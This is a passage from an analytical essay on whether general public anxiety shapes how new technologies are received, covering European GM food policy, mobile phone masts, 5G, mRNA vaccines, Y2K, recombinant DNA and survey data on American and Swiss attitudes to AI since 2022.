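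### Campaigners, shops, trade and the missing benefit

Other explanations for the European reaction do not need the food scares at all, or need them only as background.

Campaign groups contributed a lot to the controversy. Over the two years after the soya arrived, Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association and the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, formed an informal coalition. They kept campaigning between news stories, and plausibly influenced shops and ministers. Their influence on public opinion is less clear, since Marris and colleagues heard nearly the same arguments in countries with and without a fierce controversy.

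Supermarkets and food manufacturers may have mattered more for what people ate. The supermarket chain Iceland withdrew modified food in April 1998, months before Pusztai's broadcast. Its competitors then had little to lose by following, since modified soya was neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper for shoppers, and being the last to sell it was a risk. Modest public unease could therefore be enough to remove modified food from shops. Its removal also denied Europeans the chance Americans had to get used to it.

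Europe imported large quantities of modified soya for animal feed throughout the dispute. These imports are hard to explain if the restrictions were meant to protect European farmers, as American exporters have often suspected. Farmers did have an interest in keeping out cheaper crops, but many depended on foreign soya. Simple dread doesn't seem to explain the restrictions either. They were toughest on ingredients that shoppers would see on a label, and meat from animals raised on modified feed needs no label.

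Frewer attributes the reaction mainly to the lack of choice and of any benefit for consumers. In her 2004 lecture she says that it was "less to do with risk" than with people's inability to control what they ate, and that products with no obvious use to shoppers did nothing to reassure them about the industry's motives. This explains why the labelled tomato paste sold and why medicines kept their support, but not why Americans reacted differently, since the soya there was also unlabelled and no more useful to shoppers.

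The soya and BSE probably both contributed to the reaction. The soya gave Europeans a reasonable complaint about choice. Because of BSE, official reassurance was a poor answer to that complaint, and editors and retailers were quicker to take it up. If so, BSE made the reaction faster and angrier, particularly in Britain, but there would have been a dispute without it, though no one knows how much smaller.

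### The halt on approvals and the laws of 2001 and 2003

EU governments stopped voting for new genetically modified products after October 1998, although no EU law ordered the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain.

A European Union directive of March 2001 replaced the 1990 law on releasing genetically modified organisms. It limited each consent to ten years and required companies to monitor their products after approval. Two regulations of September 2003 on food and animal feed gave the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority and made companies keep records of modified ingredients at each stage. They also required labels even on products such as refined oil, in which no test can find the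 altered DNA. Approvals resumed in 2004.

Much of this responded to the complaint about choice, which would have been reasonable even without the food scares. People can want to know how their cooking oil was made without thinking it will harm them. The longer delay is harder to defend on those grounds, since governments could have written the labelling rules while continuing to assess products.

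The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in May 2003. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" in its own approval procedures. The panel also ruled against six national governments' bans on products the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on risk assessments.

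The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale, so its ruling does not prove that Europe had panicked, though it is sometimes taken that way. Its finding about the moratorium concerned procedure. Its finding about the national bans comes closer to the third premise, because the EU's scientific committees had already examined those products and had not found the dangers the governments alleged. The moratorium had ended by the time of the ruling, and the laws of 2001 and 2003 stayed in force.

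### The law on gene editing

Gene editing, mostly with a tool called CRISPR, lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the 2001 directive. Governments then asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit some of these plants. One problem was that laboratories can't always tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation, which makes the law hard to enforce. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023.

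Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then the old rules cover all edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories, with the following results:

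| Product | Rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Edited plants that nature or ordinary breeding could also produce (category 1) | Much the same as for ordinary plants |
| Plants with more complex edits (category 2) | Existing rules on modified organisms, with adaptations |
| Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide | Category 2, however small the edit |
| Plants with genes from species they could not breed with | Existing rules |
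| Modified animals and microorganisms | Existing rules |

To qualify for category 1, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its edits. The soya of 1996 carries a bacterial gene and tolerates a herbicide, either of which would disqualify it. The rules for such plants have not changed, and the regulation states that there is "no indication" that they need adapting. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also lists the treatment of organic farming, patents and farm animals among the reform's remaining limitations.

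The politics had changed more than the rules. In 1999 food companies were hurrying to drop modified ingredients, but in 2026 a coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the EU's law on new genomic techniques, according to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports that critics said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Supporters appealed to other worries. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) mentions plants that withstand drought and pests, and less dependence on imports. This resembles the appeal that advocates of nuclear power made after Russia cut off its gas, although the court case and the request for a study came well before the invasion of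 Ukraine.

There is little sign that public opinion changed first. Support for modified food was still falling in 2010, though attention to it seems to have declined since. In EFSA's survey *Food Safety in the EU* (2025), people chose their main concerns from a list. The top five were pesticide residues (39%), drug and hormone residues in meat (36%), additives (35%), microplastics (33%) and food poisoning (32%). Only 9% chose genome editing, according to Ingredients Network's *EU citizens have high food safety awareness*. That low figure doesn't establish consent, because people can't worry about something they have barely heard of. Officials, scientists and companies led this change, and the public, more concerned about pesticides, did not block it.

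A better test will come after July 2028, when food from category 1 plants will be exempt from the labelling rules for modified food. Shoppers will again be eating products of a new genetic technology without being able to tell. If Europeans in 1996 were mainly reacting to the beef scare, the new foods should meet little opposition in a year without a food scare. If they mainly objected to the lack of choice, the dispute could start again even without one.

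## Other technologies that arrived in anxious times

People usually cite nuclear power and genetically modified food as technologies that arrived in anxious times because both met resistance. Few historians write about inventions that appeared in a frightening year and met none. Most years contain a scare of some kind, so anyone who studies only the technologies that met resistance can find an anxious period behind each of them.

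A fairer test includes technologies that people accepted in anxious periods and others that they feared in calm ones. The table sorts eight cases.

| | Strong fear | Weak fear |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious period | Mobile phone masts in Britain after BSE; 5G in spring 2020; recombinant DNA in the United States in the mid-1970s | Mobile phones in Britain after BSE; mRNA vaccines in 2020 and 2021; video calling in 2020 |
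| Calm period | The Y2K computer fault in the United States | Nanotechnology in the 2000s |

Some of these placements are debatable. 5G frightened only a small minority, though a few of them set fire to phone masts. If the years after 11 September 2001 count as anxious, nanotechnology belongs one row higher.

### Phones and masts after BSE

In April 1996, weeks after ministers linked BSE to a human disease, the Sunday Times warned that mobile phones might "fry" the brain. According to Burgess's *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, the warning began a run of alarming British stories that peaked between 1997 and 1999. In 1999 the government asked the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, a group of scientists under Sir William Stewart, to investigate. *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), the group's report, also reviewed 641 press cuttings and 76 broadcasts from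 the previous 14 months. Of these, 79% alleged that phones or masts harmed health, while 9% found no harm or too little evidence to tell.

Britons kept buying mobile phones. They had about 25 million in April 2000, and by late 2001 some 42 million of the roughly 58 million people in Britain owned one. Masts were less welcome. Of the 80 letters the public sent to the Department of Health in a year, 50 were about masts and 30 about handsets. The education department received another 157 about masts in or near schools.

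The expert group called it "paradoxical" that people worry more about phone masts than about phones, because a phone held to the head exposes a person to far more radiation than a mast does. It suggested that this is because people can choose whether to use a phone but have little control over a mast. A phone is also useful to its owner, while a mast next door brings no direct benefit and may lower the value of a house.

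Comparing mobile phones with their masts is unusually informative because both belong to the same technology and arrived in Britain during the BSE scare. If BSE had made Britons more afraid of invisible hazards in general, they should have worried about phones at least as much as masts. The evidence is rough, since few people write to ministers and someone can buy a phone and still worry about it. But a general mood can't easily explain why masts caused the bigger dispute when they exposed people to less radiation.

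The group concluded that the balance of evidence did not suggest a risk to the general population. It still recommended precaution, because there was little research and some studies had found biological effects below the existing safety limits. It also wanted Britain to adopt international limits, which were about five times stricter for the public. Exposures from the larger masts were typically hundreds or thousands of times below the old limits, so the change can have made little difference to people living near one. The government promised a research programme costing several million pounds (Hansard, 2000) and began to measure emissions from masts (Hansard, 2001). A government leaflet advised children under 16 to use mobile phones only for essential purposes.

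### Who was afraid of another BSE

In *A precautionary tale*, the sociologist Adam Burgess (2003) argues that British officials did more than the public to amplify the perceived risk of mobile phones. He thinks politicians wanted to prove they had learned from BSE. The lesson they drew was that reassuring people about a small risk is disastrous, so they publicized even the smallest possible risk. He adds that ministers treated newspaper campaigns as a measure of public feeling, although the public was buying phones in record numbers. Tessa Jowell, the minister who set up the inquiry, said it was meant to "keep ahead of public anxiety".

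Wardman and Lofstedt dispute this account in *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern*. They interviewed people involved in a protest that began in October 1998, when a phone company started building a mast beside Whinney Lane in a North Yorkshire village. Residents were first angry about a damaged hedgerow and a council that would not hear their objections. After searching the internet, they added health to their complaints. One person wrote to a local newspaper arguing that X-rays, asbestos, CJD and smoking had all once been "considered 'safe'".

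About 60 protesters blocked the site with their cars, and a BBC consumer programme covered the dispute. Their MP, Phil Willis, repeated the comparison with asbestos, smoking and CJD in a Commons debate in January 1999. He urged caution to avoid "another BSE-type problem". The minister who answered him mentioned Whinney Lane, and the government announced the expert inquiry a few months later.

Wardman and Lofstedt traced the argument about CJD from a village to Parliament, and they conclude that citizens helped push ministers to take precautions. This is stronger evidence than a general claim about the national mood. But they could not examine what officials were thinking, and Willis was also drawing on letters that other members had received. Ministers may already have wanted to take precautions and used the village as an example.

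In both accounts, BSE was a reason to doubt official reassurance, whether politicians or villagers used it first. The protest was also a planning dispute, and some Whinney Lane residents who were not very worried about radiation thought the health threat would make good "PR ammunition".

The dispute over phones began independently of BSE. Burgess traces the fear to an American lawsuit in the early 1990s, after which it spread to Australia, where parents chained themselves to fences around masts. Italy passed the strictest limits in the world, while Finland, which had the highest share of phone users, largely ignored the issue. In *Lessons of the BSE blunder make scientists ultra-cautious* (Arthur, 2004), Anthony Swerdlow, the chairman of a later British review, says that scientists could hardly fail to notice what had happened over BSE, but that some uncertainty about phones would have remained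 without it. If he is right, the uncertainty was genuine and BSE affected how much officials emphasized it.

### 5G in the spring of 2020

Phone companies were installing 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, when COVID-19 began to spread. In *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues (2022) traced the first tweet connecting the two to 21 January 2020. It suggested that wireless radiation weakens the immune system. In other versions of the theory, 5G was killing people directly and the authorities had invented the pandemic to hide it.

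The idea spread slowly until late March, when several British videos promoted it and daily tweets about it quadrupled in just over a week. Arson attacks on masts began almost at once. By 2 July there had been 121 in the United Kingdom, along with 273 reports of people harassing or attacking technicians. Newspapers and broadcasters hardly mentioned the theory before the fires, so they did not start this scare as they had the one over mobile phones.

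People opposed 5G before the COVID-19 pandemic. Langguth and colleagues examined 37 of the first accounts to spread the theory linking 5G to COVID-19 and found that 27 voiced opposition to vaccines and 5G. Full Fact's *Here's where those 5G and coronavirus conspiracy theories came from* describes a man who climbed a lamppost in Gateshead in 2018 to remove what he thought was a 5G antenna. *COVID-19, 5G conspiracies and infrastructural futures* suggests that some long-standing campaigners may not have believed in a link with the virus but still found the attention useful.

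Few people believed the theory, even at the height of the attacks. BBC News' *Ofcom* reports that when Britain's media regulator surveyed people in the third week of lockdown, half had seen misinformation about the virus, and half of those, about a quarter of the sample, had seen the 5G theory. In May, 8% of respondents to King's College London's *Covid conspiracies and confusions* (2020) thought Covid symptoms were linked to 5G, and 79% said this was false. Among people aged 16 to 24, 22% believed it, compared with 2% of those aged 55 to 75. ISPreview's *Survey Identifies the Top 5G Mobile Myths Among UK People* (2020) gives an overall figure of 7% for August.

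*Covid misperceptions persist in UK and Europe* (King's College London, 2022) found that 17% of British adults endorsed the same statement in January 2022, a larger share than before. If fear of the virus had been sustaining the belief, it should have declined as the pandemic eased. However, the rise may not be real, because the later survey used a different online panel. Such figures also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Coronavirus conspiracy beliefs, mistrust, and compliance* (Garry, Ford and Johns, 2020) tested the answer options from a widely reported Oxford survey, which offered four ways to agree with a conspiracy theory and only one to disagree. When people were given a balanced choice and a "don't know" option, agreement fell by more than a third on average.

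A general outlook seems to explain who believed the theory better than a passing emotion does. *Pylons ablaze* (Jolley and Paterson, 2020) surveyed 601 Britons a week after the fires began. Average belief was only 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Belief correlated at 0.51 with a general tendency to see secret plots behind events, but at only 0.16 with how angry people felt at the time. The study has no measurements from before the pandemic, so it can't show whether the pandemic increased either that tendency or the anger.

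5G is therefore a poor example of carry-over, even though it is a famous case of a technology that people feared in an anxious time. The people who burned masts falsely believed that 5G was making them ill, so their fear was about the technology itself. The other nine-tenths of the population lived through the same pandemic and showed little sign of turning against 5G.

### Vaccines and video calls

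mRNA vaccines met less resistance than we would expect if an anxious public feared everything new. They give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. No regulator had approved such a vaccine for general use before December 2020. The technology was new, invisible and hard for most people to understand, all features that Slovic's work associates with fear.

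*Coronavirus uncertainties* (King's College London, 2020) reports a British survey from July 2020 in which 53% of respondents said they were certain or very likely to get a coronavirus vaccine if one became available, and another 20% said they were fairly likely to. Only 16% said they were unlikely to or definitely wouldn't. By the end of 2021, about 90% of people aged 12 or over in the United Kingdom had received at least one dose.

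About half of the British first doses were of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a genetically modified virus instead of mRNA. The United States is a clearer case, because about 62% of Americans had completed a first course by the end of 2021 and more than nine in ten of those had received an mRNA vaccine. Uptake overstates enthusiasm in both countries, because some people accepted a vaccine to keep a job or to travel.

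The obvious explanation is that the vaccines offered protection from the virus people feared. That fear also led the European Union to loosen its rules on genetic modification. In July 2020 it suspended parts of its 2001 directive on modified organisms for trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so that developers could test them sooner. Fear of BSE may have helped to make that directive stricter.

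A substantial minority stayed wary. In King's College London's survey of January 2022, 15% of people in Britain did not believe that nearly all scientists considered vaccines safe. In *Vaccines and the Social Amplification of Risk*, Larson, Lin and Goble connect some of this distrust to earlier scares, such as the false claim in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Worry about that vaccine had spread to other vaccines. They also point out that compulsory vaccination raises questions of political authority and personal liberty, so people may object to it even if they don't think the vaccine is dangerous.

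Support for a technology that depends on a fear may weaken when the fear fades. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. This fits the idea that people and governments tolerated an unfamiliar technology while they needed it. But the department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had criticised vaccines for many years, so the decision may reflect his views more than the public mood.

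Video calling also spread because of the pandemic. Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020. The software had faults that let strangers break into lessons and meetings, and New York City's schools stopped using it in April. They allowed it again in May, after the company improved its security. Video calling was already familiar and posed no threat to life, so its success is weaker evidence than the success of the vaccines. It does show that people in an anxious year can learn of a technology's faults, get them corrected and keep using it.

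### Fears in calmer years

People can strongly fear a technology even when they aren't already anxious. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Americans worried about this Y2K fault in the late 1990s, although unemployment was low and the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was near a record high. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion to prevent failures.

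Y2K caused few serious failures. Since countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, some of the American spending was probably unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on computers, or used foreign software that someone else had already repaired. Y2K is also an imperfect comparison because it was a known fault in old machines with a fixed date, so people could see why it might matter without already being nervous.

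Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, had the opposite history. In the early 2000s, officials and companies feared that it would provoke the same opposition as genetically modified food, and the conditions for a scare seemed to be in place. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) imagined a swarm of tiny machines that hunted people, campaigners called for a moratorium, and the Prince of Wales raised concerns, as he had about modified crops. Manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles into sunscreens and other products, usually without labelling them.

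In March 2006, about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the seller withdrew it. Tests later found no nanoparticles in the spray. By then its name had linked nanotechnology to illness, but no wider public backlash followed.

Most people hardly noticed nanotechnology, and few participants in Kahan's experiment knew much about it. The British government had commissioned an early expert report, partly because of the controversy over modified food, and this may have helped prevent a similar one. A simpler explanation is that nanotechnology was a collection of small improvements to ordinary goods, so campaigners had no single product to oppose, as they'd had with soya. We therefore can't infer much from its quiet reception about whether people would have accepted it if they had known more.

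### Recombinant DNA

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genetic material from different organisms. The scientists themselves warned of its risks in 1973. The following year, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

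The United States was then in a deep recession, and President Nixon had resigned over Watergate six months earlier. But these events can't have prompted the first warnings, which came before the oil crisis and the recession. The scientists' own work gave them reason to worry, since some of them were planning to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut.

The dispute became more public in 1976, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for such research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings, and the city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments. Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, and the new research gave him a better argument against the university. Residents of Whinney Lane used health fears against a phone company in a similar way,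 though in both cases the people complaining also had a fair point, because nobody had consulted them.

The council appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field. After several months of study, the board recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council enacted the recommendations in February 1977. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

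The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had issued the federal safeguards as guidelines in June 1976. The agency relaxed them in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, tests had suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria would be very unlikely to survive in people or cause an epidemic, and years of work had produced no known outbreak. The technology had also become useful, since modified bacteria could make human insulin for people with diabetes.

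The timing of this change counts against carry-over. Fear of recombinant DNA faded as evidence accumulated, even though Americans were gloomier in 1980 than in 1976 because of a second oil crisis, high inflation and another recession. If general anxiety had been supporting the fear, it should have lasted or grown.

### What separates the cases

The next table compares the eight cases on three features that might explain their reception.

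| | Apparent relation to the current anxiety | Direct benefit to those exposed | Could people refuse it? | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone masts | Recalled assurances about BSE | Little | No | Strong |
| Mobile phones | Recalled assurances about BSE | Large | Yes | Weak |
| 5G | Believers thought it caused the pandemic | Some | No | Strong in a minority |
| mRNA vaccines | Relieved it | Large | Mostly | Weak |
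| Video calling | Relieved it | Large | Partly | Weak |
| Recombinant DNA | Little | None at first | No | Strong, then faded |
| Y2K fault | No major anxiety | None | No | Strong |
| Nanotechnology | Little | Small | Rarely | Weak |

People accepted both of the technologies that relieved the anxiety of their time. As with nuclear power during the energy crisis, the mood doesn't fully explain the acceptance, because relief from a danger is itself a benefit.

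A technology can resemble an earlier scare without making people afraid of it. Mobile phones resembled BSE as much as masts did, because officials were again assuring people about the safety of something nobody could see. Yet most people bought phones. The resemblance probably mattered more to politicians, who would be blamed if the assurances proved wrong, than to people deciding whether to use a phone.

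Whether people could refuse a technology fits the cases better. It distinguishes phones, which people could refuse, from masts, which they could not. If video calls count as refusable, it fits every case except nanotechnology. People could rarely avoid unlabelled nanoparticles, just as they could rarely avoid the modified soya of 1996, but nanoparticles caused no comparable dispute. Lack of choice may matter only after someone has drawn attention to it. It then turns a vague worry into a complaint that people can take to a council or a supermarket.

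Eight cases are too few to establish such a rule. Suppose an irrelevant yes-or-no feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. The chance that it would match the pattern of strong and weak fear, in either direction, in at least seven of the eight cases is 18 in 256, or about 7%. But people looking for an explanation will consider several features. If they consider ten independent features, the chance that at least one fits that well by luck is about 52%.

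The problem is worse than this calculation suggests, because people have to decide what counts as strong fear, a direct benefit or a calm year, and they usually do so after they know how each case turned out. The cases are also not independent. Phone masts, mobile phones and 5G share a technology, and officials handled nanotechnology with the dispute over genetically modified food in mind.

The tables also cannot show how often anxious periods lead to fear. They contain three feared and three accepted technologies from anxious periods, but famous disputes are easier to find than quiet successes, and a different choice of cases would give a different ratio. The cases do rule out the simplest version of the claim about timing. The vaccines show that an anxious period does not always produce a hostile reception, and Y2K suggests that a hostile reception can occur without one.

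A sounder test would use patents or trade journals to list every major technology launched in certain years, regardless of what happened to it later. Before looking at how each technology was received, researchers would rate its benefits and how easily people could refuse it. They could then give forgotten technologies the same weight as famous ones like nuclear power, and check whether technologies with similar ratings fared worse in the anxious years.

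## AI releases and public worry since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when Americans already had plenty to worry about. Prices had risen by about 7% in a year, Russia's invasion of Ukraine was nine months old, and the COVID-19 public health emergency was still in force. The fourth premise is that worries like these changed how people received ChatGPT and its successors. If that is right, worry about AI should have roughly followed the general mood, after allowing for what the AI systems themselves did.

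### The mood at each release

Americans were more anxious about money during some major AI releases than during others. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was about 57, which was low but up from 50 in June, the lowest reading on record at the time. The index was about 62 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 69 when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and 58 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, it had fallen to 51.

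Depending on the survey, the years since 2022 can be described as a period of rising anxiety or of recovery. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, worry and stress had eased from their pandemic highs by 2024. But in the American Psychiatric Association's yearly poll, the share of Americans who felt more anxious than a year earlier rose from 32% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 43% in 2024.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

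Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
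| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Almost all of the change in Americans' views of AI happened in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after the release, when many people had not yet heard of the chatbot, and its results were close to those of 2021. News reports usually compare the two ends of this series, as Knight does in *Pew survey*, which makes it look as if Americans slowly soured on AI over five years.

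Pew has changed the question's wording a little. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. That sounds tamer than "AI", so the true rise since 2021 may be somewhat smaller than 15 points.

Wording also affects how negative Americans seem at any one time. Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. All five found a negative majority, but its size depended on the question. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it, as 37% did in Pew's latest. Without one, they have to choose a side, and in a March 2026 telephone poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In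 an Ipsos survey that October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Polls about the most extreme risk are harder to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That goes a little too far, because the pollsters asked only how concerned people were, and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a threat they had not thought of until the interviewer mentioned it. A Politico poll comes closer to measuring how likely people think the threat is. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced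 AI could destroy humanity.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). People can want a technology to slow down without feeling worried, because that is partly a judgement about policy.

### Mood and worry moved separately

If general gloom carries over to AI, concern about AI in Pew's surveys should rise when consumer sentiment falls. The table shows how both changed from one Pew survey to the next, with sentiment measured in the same months.

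| Period | Change in sentiment index | Change in share more concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to December 2022 | −8 | +1 |
| December 2022 to August 2023 | +10 | +14 |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | −2 | −1 |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | −7 | −1 |

Economic sentiment fell sharply twice, and concern about AI barely changed either time. Concern rose by a large amount only once, while economic sentiment was improving.

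Crowding out would explain this jump better than carry-over. Americans in 2022 may have been too preoccupied with prices and the war to think much about AI, then turned to it in 2023 when those worries eased. But there was also suddenly much more to notice about AI in 2023, so people might have turned to it anyway. A single jump can't show whether attention rose because other worries eased or because a new product attracted it.

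Consumer sentiment also measures only one kind of anxiety, economic gloom. The psychiatric association's poll is slightly more consistent with the idea that existing anxiety carries over to AI, since anxiety and concern about AI both rose between 2022 and 2023. But in 2024, more people reported increasing anxiety than in any earlier year of the poll, while concern about AI did not change.

### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

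Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) were among the few researchers who asked detailed questions about AI shortly before ChatGPT appeared and repeated them afterwards. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, they surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023.

Both surveys described seven decisions that an AI system might make:

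- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing applicants for a job interview
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents said how acceptable it would be for AI to make each of seven decisions, and how much control a human should have. The table shows their average answers across all seven.

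| | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI alone can decide | 7.9% | 6.7% (not a significant change) |

The average acceptability rating fell from about 2.8 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together, though that share fell from 72% to 67%.

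People wanted more human control over the two most ordinary uses of AI. On a scale from 1 (AI decides alone) to 4 (a human does), the preferred level rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Computers had helped price insurance and score borrowers for decades, and ChatGPT did neither. The researchers had even told respondents to think of systems such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition. So people became warier of older uses of AI after a new one appeared, much as some Britons judged geothermal drilling by their memories of fracking.

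Baumann and colleagues suggest that news of chatbots' errors and biases contributed, though they acknowledge that their study does not identify causes. The share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled over the period. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

The study can't rule out a change in the general mood as a cause, because ChatGPT's release wasn't the only major news between the surveys. Russia invaded Ukraine 12 days after the first survey closed. Swiss energy prices then rose, and in March 2023 the country's second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, collapsed. But the first survey took place during a wave of COVID-19, and Switzerland had lifted most of its restrictions by the second, so it isn't obvious in which year people were more anxious.

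Views changed more in some groups than in others. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while less educated people became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and men's only for loans. French speakers became less accepting of medical AI. War and a banking crisis affected all these groups, so a national mood could explain the results only if it affected some groups much more than others. That is possible, since people with less money have more to fear from rising prices. The groups may also have read different news about AI, or expected different things from it.

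### Fear of AI among other fears

The best data for separating fear of AI from fear in general come from the Chapman Survey of American Fears. Each year, researchers at Chapman University ask Americans about a long list of things, from corrupt officials to sharks, and report the share who are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. The survey allows a version of the comparison method described earlier, which uses a rise in unrelated fears to estimate the general mood.

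Until 2026, the main AI question in Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* was about AI replacing people in the workforce. The share who feared this rose from 46.8% in Wave 10 (2024) to 49.2% in Wave 11 (2025).

Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists changes in 62 other fears over the same year, and 41 of them also rose. The median change was a rise of 1.3 points, so fear of AI at work rose about one point more than the typical fear. Twenty-five of the 62 rose more than fear of AI at work did, including fear of "technology that I don't understand", which rose 3.7 points.

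If the median change measures the mood, then mood accounts for about half of the rise in fear of AI. But with samples of roughly 1,000 people, the margin of error on a change in any single fear is about four points, which is larger than the whole rise. The comparison with other fears is also imperfect. Fear of being unable to pay off college debt nearly doubled, from 22% to 43%, an increase so steep that it seems more likely to reflect a change in how the survey asked the question than a change in mood. However, one odd result like this hardly affects the median.

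In 2026 the survey made headlines because AI entered the top ten fears for the first time. It was conducted online in April with 1,221 adults. カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese account of the results, gives percentages for all ten fears. These percentages appear below beside the 2025 results.

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
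| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | No figure | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI harming the economy | No figure | 49.7% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
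| Terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |

Ayhan explains in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* that the two AI fears have no earlier figures because the researchers first asked separate questions about AI's harms that year. The ranking therefore can't show that either fear had grown. The AI fears ranked high in large part because other fears declined. Seven of the eight that can be compared fell by between 3 and 8 points. In 2025, a fear shared by 51.9% of people would have ranked 13th, and one shared by 49.7% would have ranked 17th.

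Tangermann writes that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one becoming seriously ill, though he adds that readers should treat the exact ranking with caution. Fear of AI's effect on politics exceeded fear of a loved one's illness by a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Fear of AI's effect on the economy ranked below fear of both illness and death in the family.

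The older question, about AI replacing workers, is more useful for tracking a trend. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) places this fear in the top 25 but outside the top ten, so its figure was at most 47.3%, the figure for tenth place. If the wording stayed the same, this fear fell by at least two percentage points from 2025, and most of the leading fears fell over the same year.

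Fear of AI replacing workers rose a little in the year when most fears rose, and fell in the year when the most common fears fell. This is some of the better evidence for the fourth premise, because a shared mood would produce that pattern. But the evidence covers only two small changes, and the pattern would also appear if the survey reached more fearful people one year than the next, or if a change in its design made everyone less likely to tick "afraid".

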